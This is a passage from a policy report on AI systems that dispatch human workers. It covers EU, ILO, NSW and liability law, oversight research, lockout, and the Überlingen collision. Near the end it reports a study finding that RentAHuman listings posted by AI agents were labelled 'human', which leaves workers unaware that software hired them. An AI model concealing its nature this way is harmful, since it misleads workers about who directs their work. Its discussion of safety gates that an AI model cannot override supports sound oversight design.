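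But the safety rules in Article 12 protect only people with an employment relationship, while Articles 10 and 11 also cover the self-employed. The directive narrows this gap by legally presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A courier may still need to win a dispute over her employment status before she can rely on the safety rules. Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can attract fines up to the higher ceiling in EU data-protection law, while each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 12.

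RentAHuman would be a hard case for the directive's definitions. The directive covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, and it makes the platform responsible for explaining, overseeing and reviewing decisions. But on RentAHuman, the software that creates the task and chooses the worker often belongs to a client. The platform's contact person might be able to explain why a worker's profile appeared in a search, but not why a client's agent wanted a parcel left at a particular door.

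States had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and few did. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver, added Lithuania and reported that only these four had met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

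A directive binds governments, so until a state adopts the national rules, a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. The Commission can take a late state to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over another directive, on whistle-blowers. Such cases take a long time, and the fines do not go to the workers who lacked protection in the meantime.

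Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the text, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. But in December 2025 the Commission also began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, which could bring rules on algorithmic management to workplaces other than platforms.

### ILO Convention 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. Its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193), adopted on 12 June 2026, covers platform workers whatever their employment status. A self-employed courier would not have to prove that she is an employee to be covered, although a state may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms after consulting employers and unions.

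Its provisions on automated systems are looser than the EU's. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, that automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions or access to jobs. Article 14 calls on states to ensure "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work, which include a safe and healthy working environment. It doesn't specify what responsible use means when software assigns physical tasks, such as climbing a ladder.

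Under Article 15, workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that adversely affect their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review, but only of decisions that withhold money due to them, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both processes.

The right to a review therefore does not cover the content of an order. Suppose an app tells a courier to deliver to a building where the staircase has collapsed. She can ask for a review if she refuses and the app suspends her, or if it withholds her pay. Article 15 does not give her the right to have a person reconsider the delivery itself. If the assignment counts as a significant decision about her working arrangements, she might obtain an explanation of why the app sent her there, but the explanation would not change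 the order.

Article 5 of the convention covers that situation. States must ensure that platform workers can leave a job without undue penalty if they reasonably believe that it poses "an imminent and serious danger" to life or health. Workers who leave must tell the platform promptly. Employees in many countries have long had a similar right, and the convention extends it to people whom platforms classify as self-employed.

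Article 5 works faster than any review because the courier does not have to wait for an overseer, and it leaves the decision to the person who can see the staircase. But its threshold is high. A fourteenth hour of deliveries may be dangerous without being imminently dangerous, and a worker who is only uneasy about an order may not be confident that a tribunal would find her belief reasonable.

The right to leave lets her avoid the danger, and the review gives her some way to challenge a deactivation that follows. She has less recourse if the platform instead sends her fewer jobs, because Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of lost access to work but not to a review of it.

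None of this can be in force before June 2027. The convention takes effect twelve months after two states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales chose a different legal method when its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in February 2026. The law firm Mallesons' account of the passed Act, *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, quotes the responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, telling parliament that when businesses delegate tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact".

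The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The new section 21A requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system's allocation of work does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. The duty has no test of personal traits and is not limited to platforms. Of the laws discussed here, this one most clearly covers the water company's order to its own technician.

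Section 21A also tells businesses to consider whether the system leads to any of the following:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

The list reflects the experience of warehouses and delivery apps. It does not mention the hazards of a site, the qualifications of the person sent there or a way to refuse the work. The general duty is broad enough to cover all of these, but a company that assessed only the four listed risks could approve a dispatch system without checking whether anyone had isolated the pump.

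The section also does not require a human overseer. The business must achieve a safe result, but it may do so with a supervisor, an automatic check or a ban on certain orders. Mallesons sensibly advises employers to ensure human oversight of these systems, but the firm's advice goes beyond what the section requires. The law gives supporters of mandatory oversight a business that is responsible for safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the technician can ring a person.

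Union officials who hold a safety entry permit will be able to require a business to help them inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to A$66,770. An official who arrives two days later can't stop a bad order, but may find a pattern that is hard to see from any single job, such as software that has been sending technicians out after twelve-hour shifts for months.

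Lawyers have disagreed about when these provisions take effect. The summary by state regulator SafeWork NSW, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, says that only the provisions on preparing guidelines took effect when the Act received assent on 18 February, and that the rest will start by proclamation after the guidelines are published. The law firm Holding Redlich read the Act as allowing section 21A to start earlier, and LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (2026) told businesses in July that unions already had the new inspection powers.

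The regulator's account is the safer one to follow. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* gives no start date for section 21A and describes public consultation on the guidelines as still to come. The inspection power cannot begin until a month after the guidelines are published. The Act may not last long after that, because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal it if they win the next election. Many commentators also consider section 21A unnecessary, arguing that the existing duty of care covers new technology.

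### Making oversight more than a formality

A company could comply with the European laws on paper and still leave its workers no safer. It could name a supervisor, give her a day's training and a cancel button, and then send her more orders than she can check. If a proper check takes six minutes, because she has to look at the readings and ring the site, she can check 80 orders in an eight-hour shift. If the software issues 200, the other 120 go out unchecked under her name.

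Ben Green made a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the available evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight those policies expect. The policies could then do harm, because the presence of a human made a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they put the algorithm into service.

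Green's survey covered government decisions, many of which take longer to check than a repair order. An official who receives a score predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime may wait years to learn whether it was right, or may never find out. A supervisor who questions a pump order can ask the technician what she sees and have an answer in a minute. Dispatchers may therefore be better placed to correct software than the survey suggests, provided they have time to ask. The child-protection trial described earlier also suggests this.

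In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The European laws support some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | At the water company | Support in the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive |
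|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The supervisor can cancel the job before the technician opens the pump | Strong: both require authority, and both mention overriding |
| Epistemic access | She understands the forecast and knows what the technician has found | Partial: both require competence, but neither expressly requires information from the site |
| Self-control | She is alert and has time to think | Weak: the directive requires sufficient staff, but neither law limits the number of orders per person |
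| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch bad orders and loses nothing by cancelling one | Mixed: only the directive protects overseers from dismissal and discipline |

The protection in the last row may be more important than it looks. A supervisor's manager can see the delay when she cancels a sound order, but nobody can be sure that cancelling a dangerous one prevented an accident. Without protection, the evidence her employer sees will tend to count against her for being careful. A bonus based on the number of completed jobs would also penalize caution, even if nobody threatened to dismiss her, so a company that wants honest oversight has to look at her pay as well.

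The lack of site information is harder to fix. A company could appoint the technician to oversee the orders she receives, and the AI Act does not obviously prevent this. She would have the best view of the pump, but she would also need training, the authority to reverse an order and protection if she used that authority. Otherwise the company would make her responsible for the orders while keeping the power over them. She also could not see that the software had sent nineteen colleagues to the same false alarm, so someone would still have to monitor the whole system.

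A company could test whether a supervisor is effective by mixing deliberately faulty orders into a drill, with no technician receiving them, and recording how many she catches at her normal workload. Counting her interventions is not enough, because a supervisor who cancels none of 1,000 orders may be overseeing excellent software or may have stopped reading them. Neither European law expressly requires such a test. The evaluation required every two years under the European Union's directive would be a natural place for one, since workers' representatives take part and could ask to see the results.

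## The case for engineered controls over human judgement

A supervisor who caught 95 of every 100 faulty orders in a drill would be very good at her job, but five would still reach a technician. Many safety engineers therefore object to relying on either the supervisor or the technician as the last check. They want that check to be a physical device, or a control simple enough to test thoroughly, that still works when the AI system is wrong and everyone is in a hurry.

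### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a five-level hierarchy of controls, from those that remove a hazard down to those that rely on people to avoid it. The pump repair could involve all five levels.

| Level | Example at the water company | What people have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The company buys pumps whose bearings never need replacing on site | Nothing during the job |
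| Substitution | The technician cleans parts with a water-based product instead of a flammable solvent | Bring the right product |
| Engineering controls | A fixed guard covers the shaft, and a lock holds the power switch open | Use the devices and maintain them |
| Administrative controls | A written procedure requires a supervisor's approval | Follow the procedure every time |
| Protective equipment | The technician wears gloves and eye protection | Wear it, and wear the right kind |

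A supervisor's approval is an administrative control, which puts it near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. An instruction forbidding the AI system to send anyone into a confined space alone ranks equally low, because it protects workers only if the system follows it every time. The hierarchy is a guide to which controls to consider first, and a good procedure can protect workers better than a badly fitted guard.

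The hierarchy of controls also applies to the work order itself. If the pump is due to stop for planned maintenance on Thursday and the bearing will last until then, the software can combine the two jobs. This eliminates the risk of a separate visit, which a better warning on the technician's phone would not do.

### Why attention fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make human judgement less dependable. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. They also expect her to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a display where almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they rarely use. The operator also has the least time to work out what is going on when she has to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the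 systems that rarely need human intervention may need the most spending on operator training.

Suppose the water company's software gets 999 of every 1,000 orders right, and its supervisor checks 80 a day. She will see a faulty order about once every twelve or thirteen working days, and on all the other days she will be right to approve everything. If the software improved, she would get even less practice at catching faulty orders.

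The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. It also uses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. Ben Green similarly warns that oversight policies move responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose an algorithm to the front-line staff who work with it.

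Bainbridge's argument supports the view that a lapse of attention should not be enough to injure someone. She did not go as far as concluding that designers should remove people, since the operators she described were there because designers could not automate everything.

### Keeping the safety function separate

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI can plan a robot's route but must not decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. He says a separate safety system should make that decision by "defined, verifiable logic" and should work even when the navigation system misinterprets its surroundings. Bearman is the chief safety officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale, so he has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers. But a survey of the field, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*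 (2026), also recommends that protection against collisions and excessive force stay independent of the model that plans the task, and that the model be unable to override it directly.

Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes the usual division of labour, in which the AI layer interprets the task, a controller manages motion, and the safety system governs when and how the robot can move. When the AI system directs a person, there is no motor to cut off, so the barrier has to go either between the software and the technician's phone or at the equipment. A barrier between the software and the phone would be a gate, meaning a check outside the AI model that blocks an order or action that breaks a rule or lacks approval. It could block an order sending one person alone into a confined space, however the model described the job.

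A gate designed to be separate from the AI system may still depend on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that several sensors may share a clock, a power supply or a calibration procedure, and so fail together. The gate could have the same weakness. If the AI system's job description wrongly says that the pump stands in the open air, and the gate has no other source of information, it will approve the job. The gate needs its own source, such as the company's register of confined spaces.

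The chip maker NVIDIA takes almost the opposite position. It contends that traditional safety, built for structured environments, no longer works once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". NVIDIA sells a platform for this purpose, but it has a point about detection. A learned system may detect a person crouching behind a pallet whom a simple beam would miss. The two positions are compatible if the learned detector can trigger a stop but never prevent one, and a simple, tested circuit can still cut the power when the detector has found no one.

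### The safeguarding distance

A barrier also has to act in time. Suppose a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, stops a machine when somebody walks through it. The person keeps moving while the machine slows down, so the curtain must stand far enough away. The traditional formula for the distance is:

S = K × T + C

Here S is the required distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the beams before the curtain detects it. If a person walks at 1,600 millimetres per second, the machine takes 0.5 seconds to become safe, and C is 200 millimetres, then S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 200 = 1,000 millimetres. If worn brakes lengthen that time to 0.7 seconds, the required distance rises to 1,320 millimetres, and a curtain installed at 1,000 millimetres is now 320 millimetres too close.

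The current international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. DDS replaces C and, according to the trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation, depends on whether a person can reach over, through or under the beams. Z adds supplementary distances. With DDS at 200 millimetres and Z at 100, the curtain in the example would stand 1,100 millimetres away. The old formula still shows the principle, but nobody should use it to install a light curtain.

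The standard explicitly covers only people aged 14 or over and excludes those who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Somebody running at four metres per second would cover two metres in the half-second the machine needs.

Moving machines need to keep a distance from people that changes with the machine's speed. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026), a set of slides on a mobile robot guided by AI, requires the robot to stay further from people than its braking distance. The robot must also slow to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within one metre.

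If a supervisor on the loop needs 30 seconds to notice a bad order, cancel it and get the technician to read the message, the technician can walk 48 metres in that time.

### Lockout

Lockout gives each worker physical control over the energy that could injure them. In the United States, a federal standard requires it for much servicing work. At the water company it would go roughly as follows:

1. The technician identifies every source of energy, including the electricity supply and the water pressure on both sides of the pump, and tells the people affected.
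2. She stops the pump in the normal way.
3. She opens the main power switch and closes the valves on either side.
4. She fastens her own padlock to each of them, with a tag bearing her name, and keeps the key. A colleague on the same job adds his own lock.
5. She drains the remaining pressure and blocks any part that could still move.
6. She tries to start the pump, checks that it stays dead, and returns the control to "off".
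7. After the repair, she clears away her tools, checks that nobody is in the way, and removes her lock. Her colleague removes his.

Between steps 4 and 7, any start command from the software will have no effect because the motor has no power supply. This override is built into the equipment, so the technician does not have to dispute the command, reach a supervisor or even know that the command was sent. With two locks, neither worker can restore the power while the other is inside.

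A status in a database gives no such protection. An entry that reads "pump 4 disabled" may stop the usual program from starting the motor, but another program, a fault or a well-meaning operator can change the entry. For much the same reason, the American standard does not accept push buttons and other control-circuit devices as isolation. An AI system has no part in deciding whether to remove an absent worker's lock. The standard lets an employer remove it only if the employer checks that she has left the site, tries to reach her, and makes sure she knows before she starts work again.

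The National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* suggests that AI could detect missing locks or live equipment, while people remain responsible for procedures, training and inspections. The employer cannot hand its legal duties to a vendor or an algorithm. Using software to detect a missing lock seems sensible, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof that the power is off.

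Lockout still depends on the worker applying it. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the safety fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally started the robot. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would stop the arm, so they could not help him. In 1984 an American worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

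AI-directed work can give technicians another reason to skip lockout. Suppose lockout takes 25 minutes and the software learned its deadlines from technicians who cut it short. An order to finish by 14:00 then pressures the next technician to do the same. A company that wants technicians to use their locks has to schedule time for lockout and exclude that time from any measure of speed.

### The Überlingen collision

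On the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, and a centre in Zurich was controlling them. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by their transponder signals. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic, then advises them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

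BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev had just begun its descent |
| 33 | A Tupolev copilot pointed out the advice to climb; the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down |
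| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster, and it did |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their descent, but the controller did not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot said so again |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. One crew was following instructions from a machine, and the other was following instructions from a person.

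The controller was covering two workstations and handling a delayed Airbus while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which switched off a visual collision warning without his knowledge. The main telephone system was down and its backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger about two minutes before the collision could not reach him. When the Zurich controller repeated his instruction, he also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although it was on their left.

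The controller had older information than the aircraft's TCAS units. His screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after its TCAS advice, and TCAS did not automatically send its advice to controllers. The Tupolev's captain had good reason to trust a licensed controller watching a radar, but he did not know how little that controller could see.

The two crews also differed in their preparation, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS advisories in a simulator, and the captain began to respond within two seconds. The Tupolev pilots had passed the theory and trained in an aircraft on the ground, but had no simulator practice. Neither pilot at the controls had experienced a real advisory. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet prohibited any manoeuvre against TCAS advice.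 The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

There had been a warning on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), the pilots saw each other and the aircraft missed each other by 35 feet.

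### Following the system over the controller

Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advice whatever a controller says. International Civil Aviation Organization procedures now require pilots to respond at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following the advice would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the conflict is over.

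The ban on opposite manoeuvres matters even when a crew does not fully comply with TCAS. The Tupolev crew's worst choice was to manoeuvre opposite to the TCAS instruction. If they had ignored both TCAS and the controller and stayed level, a Boeing descending at the ordinary rate of 1,500 feet per minute would have passed roughly 700 feet below them, which would probably have been enough to avoid a collision.

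Whether one crew complies also affects the other. If 95% of crews follow the advice and their decisions are independent, both will follow it in only about 90% of encounters. BFU therefore recommended audits of how consistently crews respond, along with simulator training for Russian crews.

The exceptions to following TCAS advice are narrow. A warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority over it. The Boeing's manual also allowed the crew not to follow the advice if they could see the other aircraft and were sure of a safer course, but this is a weak safeguard at night, when pilots cannot judge a distant aircraft's altitude by eye.

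Überlingen is strong evidence against a general rule that human judgement should always take priority, but it does not show that a technician should obey a language model. TCAS performs one narrow task, and engineers can test its logic against huge numbers of simulated encounters before an airline relies on it. Its limits are also known. The Tupolev's manual listed the heights below which the system gives no advice to climb or descend, and stated that it cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder. Most importantly, the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their advice.

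A language model that dispatches technicians has none of this by default. It may order anything from a delivery to a high-voltage repair, and no one can list all the situations in which it will go wrong. If it tells one technician to open a valve, nothing ensures that it has told the technician downstream to stay clear. It resembles the Zurich controller more than TCAS because it handles many jobs at once with an incomplete, slightly outdated picture of the scene. A company could give a narrow, well-tested alarm, such as a gas detector that triggers an evacuation, priority over a supervisor. Giving a general-purpose agent the same priority would require the kind of evidence that supports TCAS, which does not exist for the agent.

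### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Engineers can only build a barrier against a hazard they have thought of. In 2018 a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. Bearman writes that the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what it was carrying. He believes that a site assessment would reveal such a gap, and notes that a US standard now requires warehouse operators to make one before they install robots. An assessment might have worked in New Jersey if the assessors had considered the contents of the cans.

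Field work makes this much harder, because the site can change after the assessment. The construction crew beside Whatcott's transformer might have arrived that morning. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) describes a related problem with software that ranks jobs by risk. It may give a job a low score because nobody has been hurt doing it, even though the weather or the crew's experience has changed. The law firm advises companies to let supervisors and safety staff stop work whatever the software indicates.

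*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that a fixed rule cannot always separate safe orders from dangerous ones, because the same action can have different consequences in different conditions. Opening a valve may be harmless at noon but lethal an hour later if a colleague has climbed into the pipe downstream. Stopping is not always safe either, since a robot may first have to put down a person or a hot load it is carrying.

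Some work also has to be done with the barrier removed. A technician may need to hear a pump running to tell whether its bearing is worn, and she cannot do that with the power locked off. While the pump runs, she relies on guards, distance and her own judgement for protection.

Adding protection should therefore be easier than removing it. Any worker should be able to add protection by refusing an order, stopping the job or fitting a lock. Removing a barrier should require a defined procedure and, where possible, a second person, as removing an absent worker's padlock does. Neither the AI system nor a supervisor in a hurry should be able to remove a barrier alone. The exception is a barrier that has itself become a danger. For example, a walk-in cooler has a release handle on the inside so that a person trapped there can get out without anyone's approval.

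## The case for relying on existing safety and liability law

Many employers see no need for a special law on orders from software. A water company that sends a technician to open a pressurised pump has to make the job safe whether the order came from a foreman, a spreadsheet or an AI system. If the company doesn't, a regulator can prosecute it, and a technician who is hurt can claim compensation. The hazard is water under pressure, which safety law covered long before companies used language models to dispatch technicians.

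Liability can also correct the flaw in Whatcott's dispatch rule, under which a company recorded a $500 profit on visits that exposed the technician to an expected harm of $1,000. If the company has to pay for injuries, it must count that $1,000 as a cost, and the visits are no longer worthwhile. Liability also leaves the company, which knows its pumps better than a legislator does, to decide how to avoid the cost.

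The founder of an errand marketplace could add that most tasks software assigns to people are harmless. A rule designed for high-voltage repairs would make little sense for the agent that sent someone to buy more beer for a convention. On this view, before writing new rules, legislators should wait until they can identify injuries that existing law failed to prevent or compensate.

### The employer's general duty

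The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia all have a broad safety duty that applies whatever tools an employer uses.

| Country | What the duty requires | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| United States (1970 Act) | A workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm | Employees |
| United Kingdom (1974 Act) | Health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable | Employees and, under a separate duty, other people whom the business puts at risk |
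| Australia (model law of 2011) | Health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable | Workers, including contractors |

The "reasonably practicable" test in English law is stricter than the dispatch rule. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a small expected profit would not excuse a dangerous visit.

The American duty depends on whether the employer or its industry recognises the hazard. Recognition is easy to show for a pressurised pump, but harder when the danger comes from how the software allocates work, for example when it gives one technician so many jobs in a row that she is too tired to work safely.

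Regulators enforce these duties through inspections, fines and prosecutions. An injured worker usually needs a separate legal route to compensation, and how well that route works depends heavily on who sent her to the job.

### Employers' objections in New South Wales

Employer groups made this case when New South Wales proposed its law on digital work systems. In the Australian Industry Group's *Statement on proposed new NSW WHS duties and rights* (November 2025), its state head, Helen Waldron, called the changes "entirely unnecessary" because employers already had to provide safe workplaces. She expected the unclear new obligations to cause disputes. In December, an alliance of ten business groups objected to compliance costs "without any meaningful safety improvements for workers", according to Business NSW's *New AI laws a costly mess wrapped in red tape* (2025). The alliance also wanted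 the government to define the problem more clearly and opposed departing from safety laws that most Australian states share. Dynamic Business reported that the government had introduced the bill without a regulatory impact statement.

Much of the opposition concerned the unions' power to inspect software. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, gives the example of a builder who runs the whole business through one portal. An official checking how the software allocates work might also see the builder's profit margin on wages, or learn that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning. The Australian Industry Group's *Passage of fundamentally flawed and unwarranted digital work systems bill in NSW* also raises concerns about workers' health records. The Act excuses a business from giving access that would break another state or federal law, but this exception may not cover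 profit margins.

The objection that section 21A is unnecessary weakens the objection that it is costly. If the old duty already required employers to check that software allocates work safely, a careful employer has done most of what section 21A requires. The NSW Government said that the bill "clarifies and adds to" existing duties. The cost objection still has some force, because even a careful business would have to document its checks and interpret terms such as "excessive" workloads. It is stronger against the vague terms and the inspection power than against the basic duty to allocate work safely. Neither the Australian Industry Group nor Business NSW gave a figure for the cost in its 2025 statement.

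National policy in Australia has stayed closer to what employers wanted. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, has issued guidance warning that introducing or changing AI at work may create or alter safety risks, as Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported in July 2026. Safe Work Australia's later review of the shared safety laws proposes a national strategy on AI hazards, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026). Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026) describes the plan as monitoring AI for opportunities to regulate it.

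Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable only if somebody collects the evidence. An accident report may record that a technician fell from a ladder at 15:40 but omit that software sent her there at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Governments could ask for such details on accident forms at little cost, whether or not they later pass a special law.

### A technician hurt on her employer's order

Suppose the water company's system orders a technician to replace a bearing by 14:00. Its records wrongly show that an upstream valve is closed. The deadline leaves too little time for a full lockout, so she skips the last pressure check, and a jet of water breaks her arm.

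The company cannot pass the blame to the software. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and an AI agent is not a person. Li, an actuary, treats it as settled in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for insurers, that AI agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. One of Li's examples is a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. A California court allowed the case to proceed in 2024, but it concerns hiring, so it is only indirect evidence about liability for injuries.

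In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the taskforce's conclusion that the ordinary law of negligence applies. A claimant must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her injury.

The technician has a further advantage because her employer owes her a safe system of work. This duty is non-delegable, so the employer remains responsible for it whoever or whatever does the planning. The taskforce thinks the employer would probably be liable if AI caused the harm that the duty exists to prevent, even if the employer was not careless in deciding to use AI. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's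 earlier statements on digital assets.

A contractor may also have fitted the valve sensor badly, and the software vendor may have ignored conflicting readings. If it is impossible to show that any one failure was decisive, the technician may still win her claim by proving that each breach materially contributed to her injury. English courts already take this approach in some industrial disease cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle they could not extend it to AI.

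The company would probably argue that she should have finished the lockout. Under the rule of contributory negligence, a court that valued her injury at £100,000 and found her 25% responsible would award her £75,000. The taskforce's example of this rule is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing of serious hazards that another route would avoid. But a driver can usually ignore a route without consequences, while an employee may expect trouble if she misses a deadline. A court that overlooked this difference would reduce her damages because she obeyed her employer.

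In the United States, an injured worker normally claims workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault. In exchange, the worker usually loses the right to sue the employer for negligence, but may still be able to sue the software vendor.

### Claims against the software's maker

In the European Union, a claim against the vendor should become easier. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers software and AI. The harm can include psychological injury, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a dispatch system that the water company installed in 2025 would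 generally remain under the old rules.

The technician would still have to show that the software was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong forecast does not prove this, since nobody expects every forecast to be right. Software that treats a valve as closed when two of its sensors disagree is more likely to count as defective. Article 10 allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, which should help claimants who cannot examine the code. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions because it fears that countries will apply them differently. By June 2026 Hungary had fully adopted the directive, while other states were at very different stages.

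A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that negligence claims under English law will fall more often on companies that build or use an application. These companies may be unable to recover the cost from the developer of the underlying model. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. But Pinsent Masons explains that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people.

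### A freelancer hurt on an unknown party's order

Suppose an AI agent on a marketplace offers a freelancer $60 to photograph a ventilation unit on a warehouse roof. She accepts, climbs up and falls through a skylight. Her injury may be as bad as the technician's, but she does not know who wanted the photograph.

| | Technician at the water company | Freelancer on the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The water company | Possibly none: the client may say it bought a service, and the platform may say it only introduced them |
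| Source of the order | The company's own system | An account whose owner she may not know |
| General safety duty | Applies in all three countries | May bind a business client in the United Kingdom or Australia; the American duty protects only employees |
| Main claim | Workers' compensation in the United States, or a claim against the employer in England | Negligence by the client, the platform or the warehouse's owner |
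| Likely payer | The employer's insurer | Uncertain |

The warehouse's owner may be the easiest party to find. Owners owe lawful visitors a duty of care, but they usually owe much less to someone who climbs onto the roof without permission. If the agent never asked for permission, its mistake could weaken her claim against the owner.

Finding the client is harder. Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) studied 303 RentAHuman listings, 99 of which clients had posted through programming interfaces instead of the website. A data field described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303, including all 99. A worker cannot tell from that label whether software hired her, let alone who owns the software. A court might order the platform to hand over account and payment records, but these may lead only to a cryptocurrency wallet or a company abroad.

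Insurance is a third uncertainty. Li reports that insurers have not settled how to price coverage for agents' mistakes, because the agents behave unpredictably and leave sparse records. A freelancer often has no workers' compensation, and a client's ordinary policy may not cover an errand the client never knew about.

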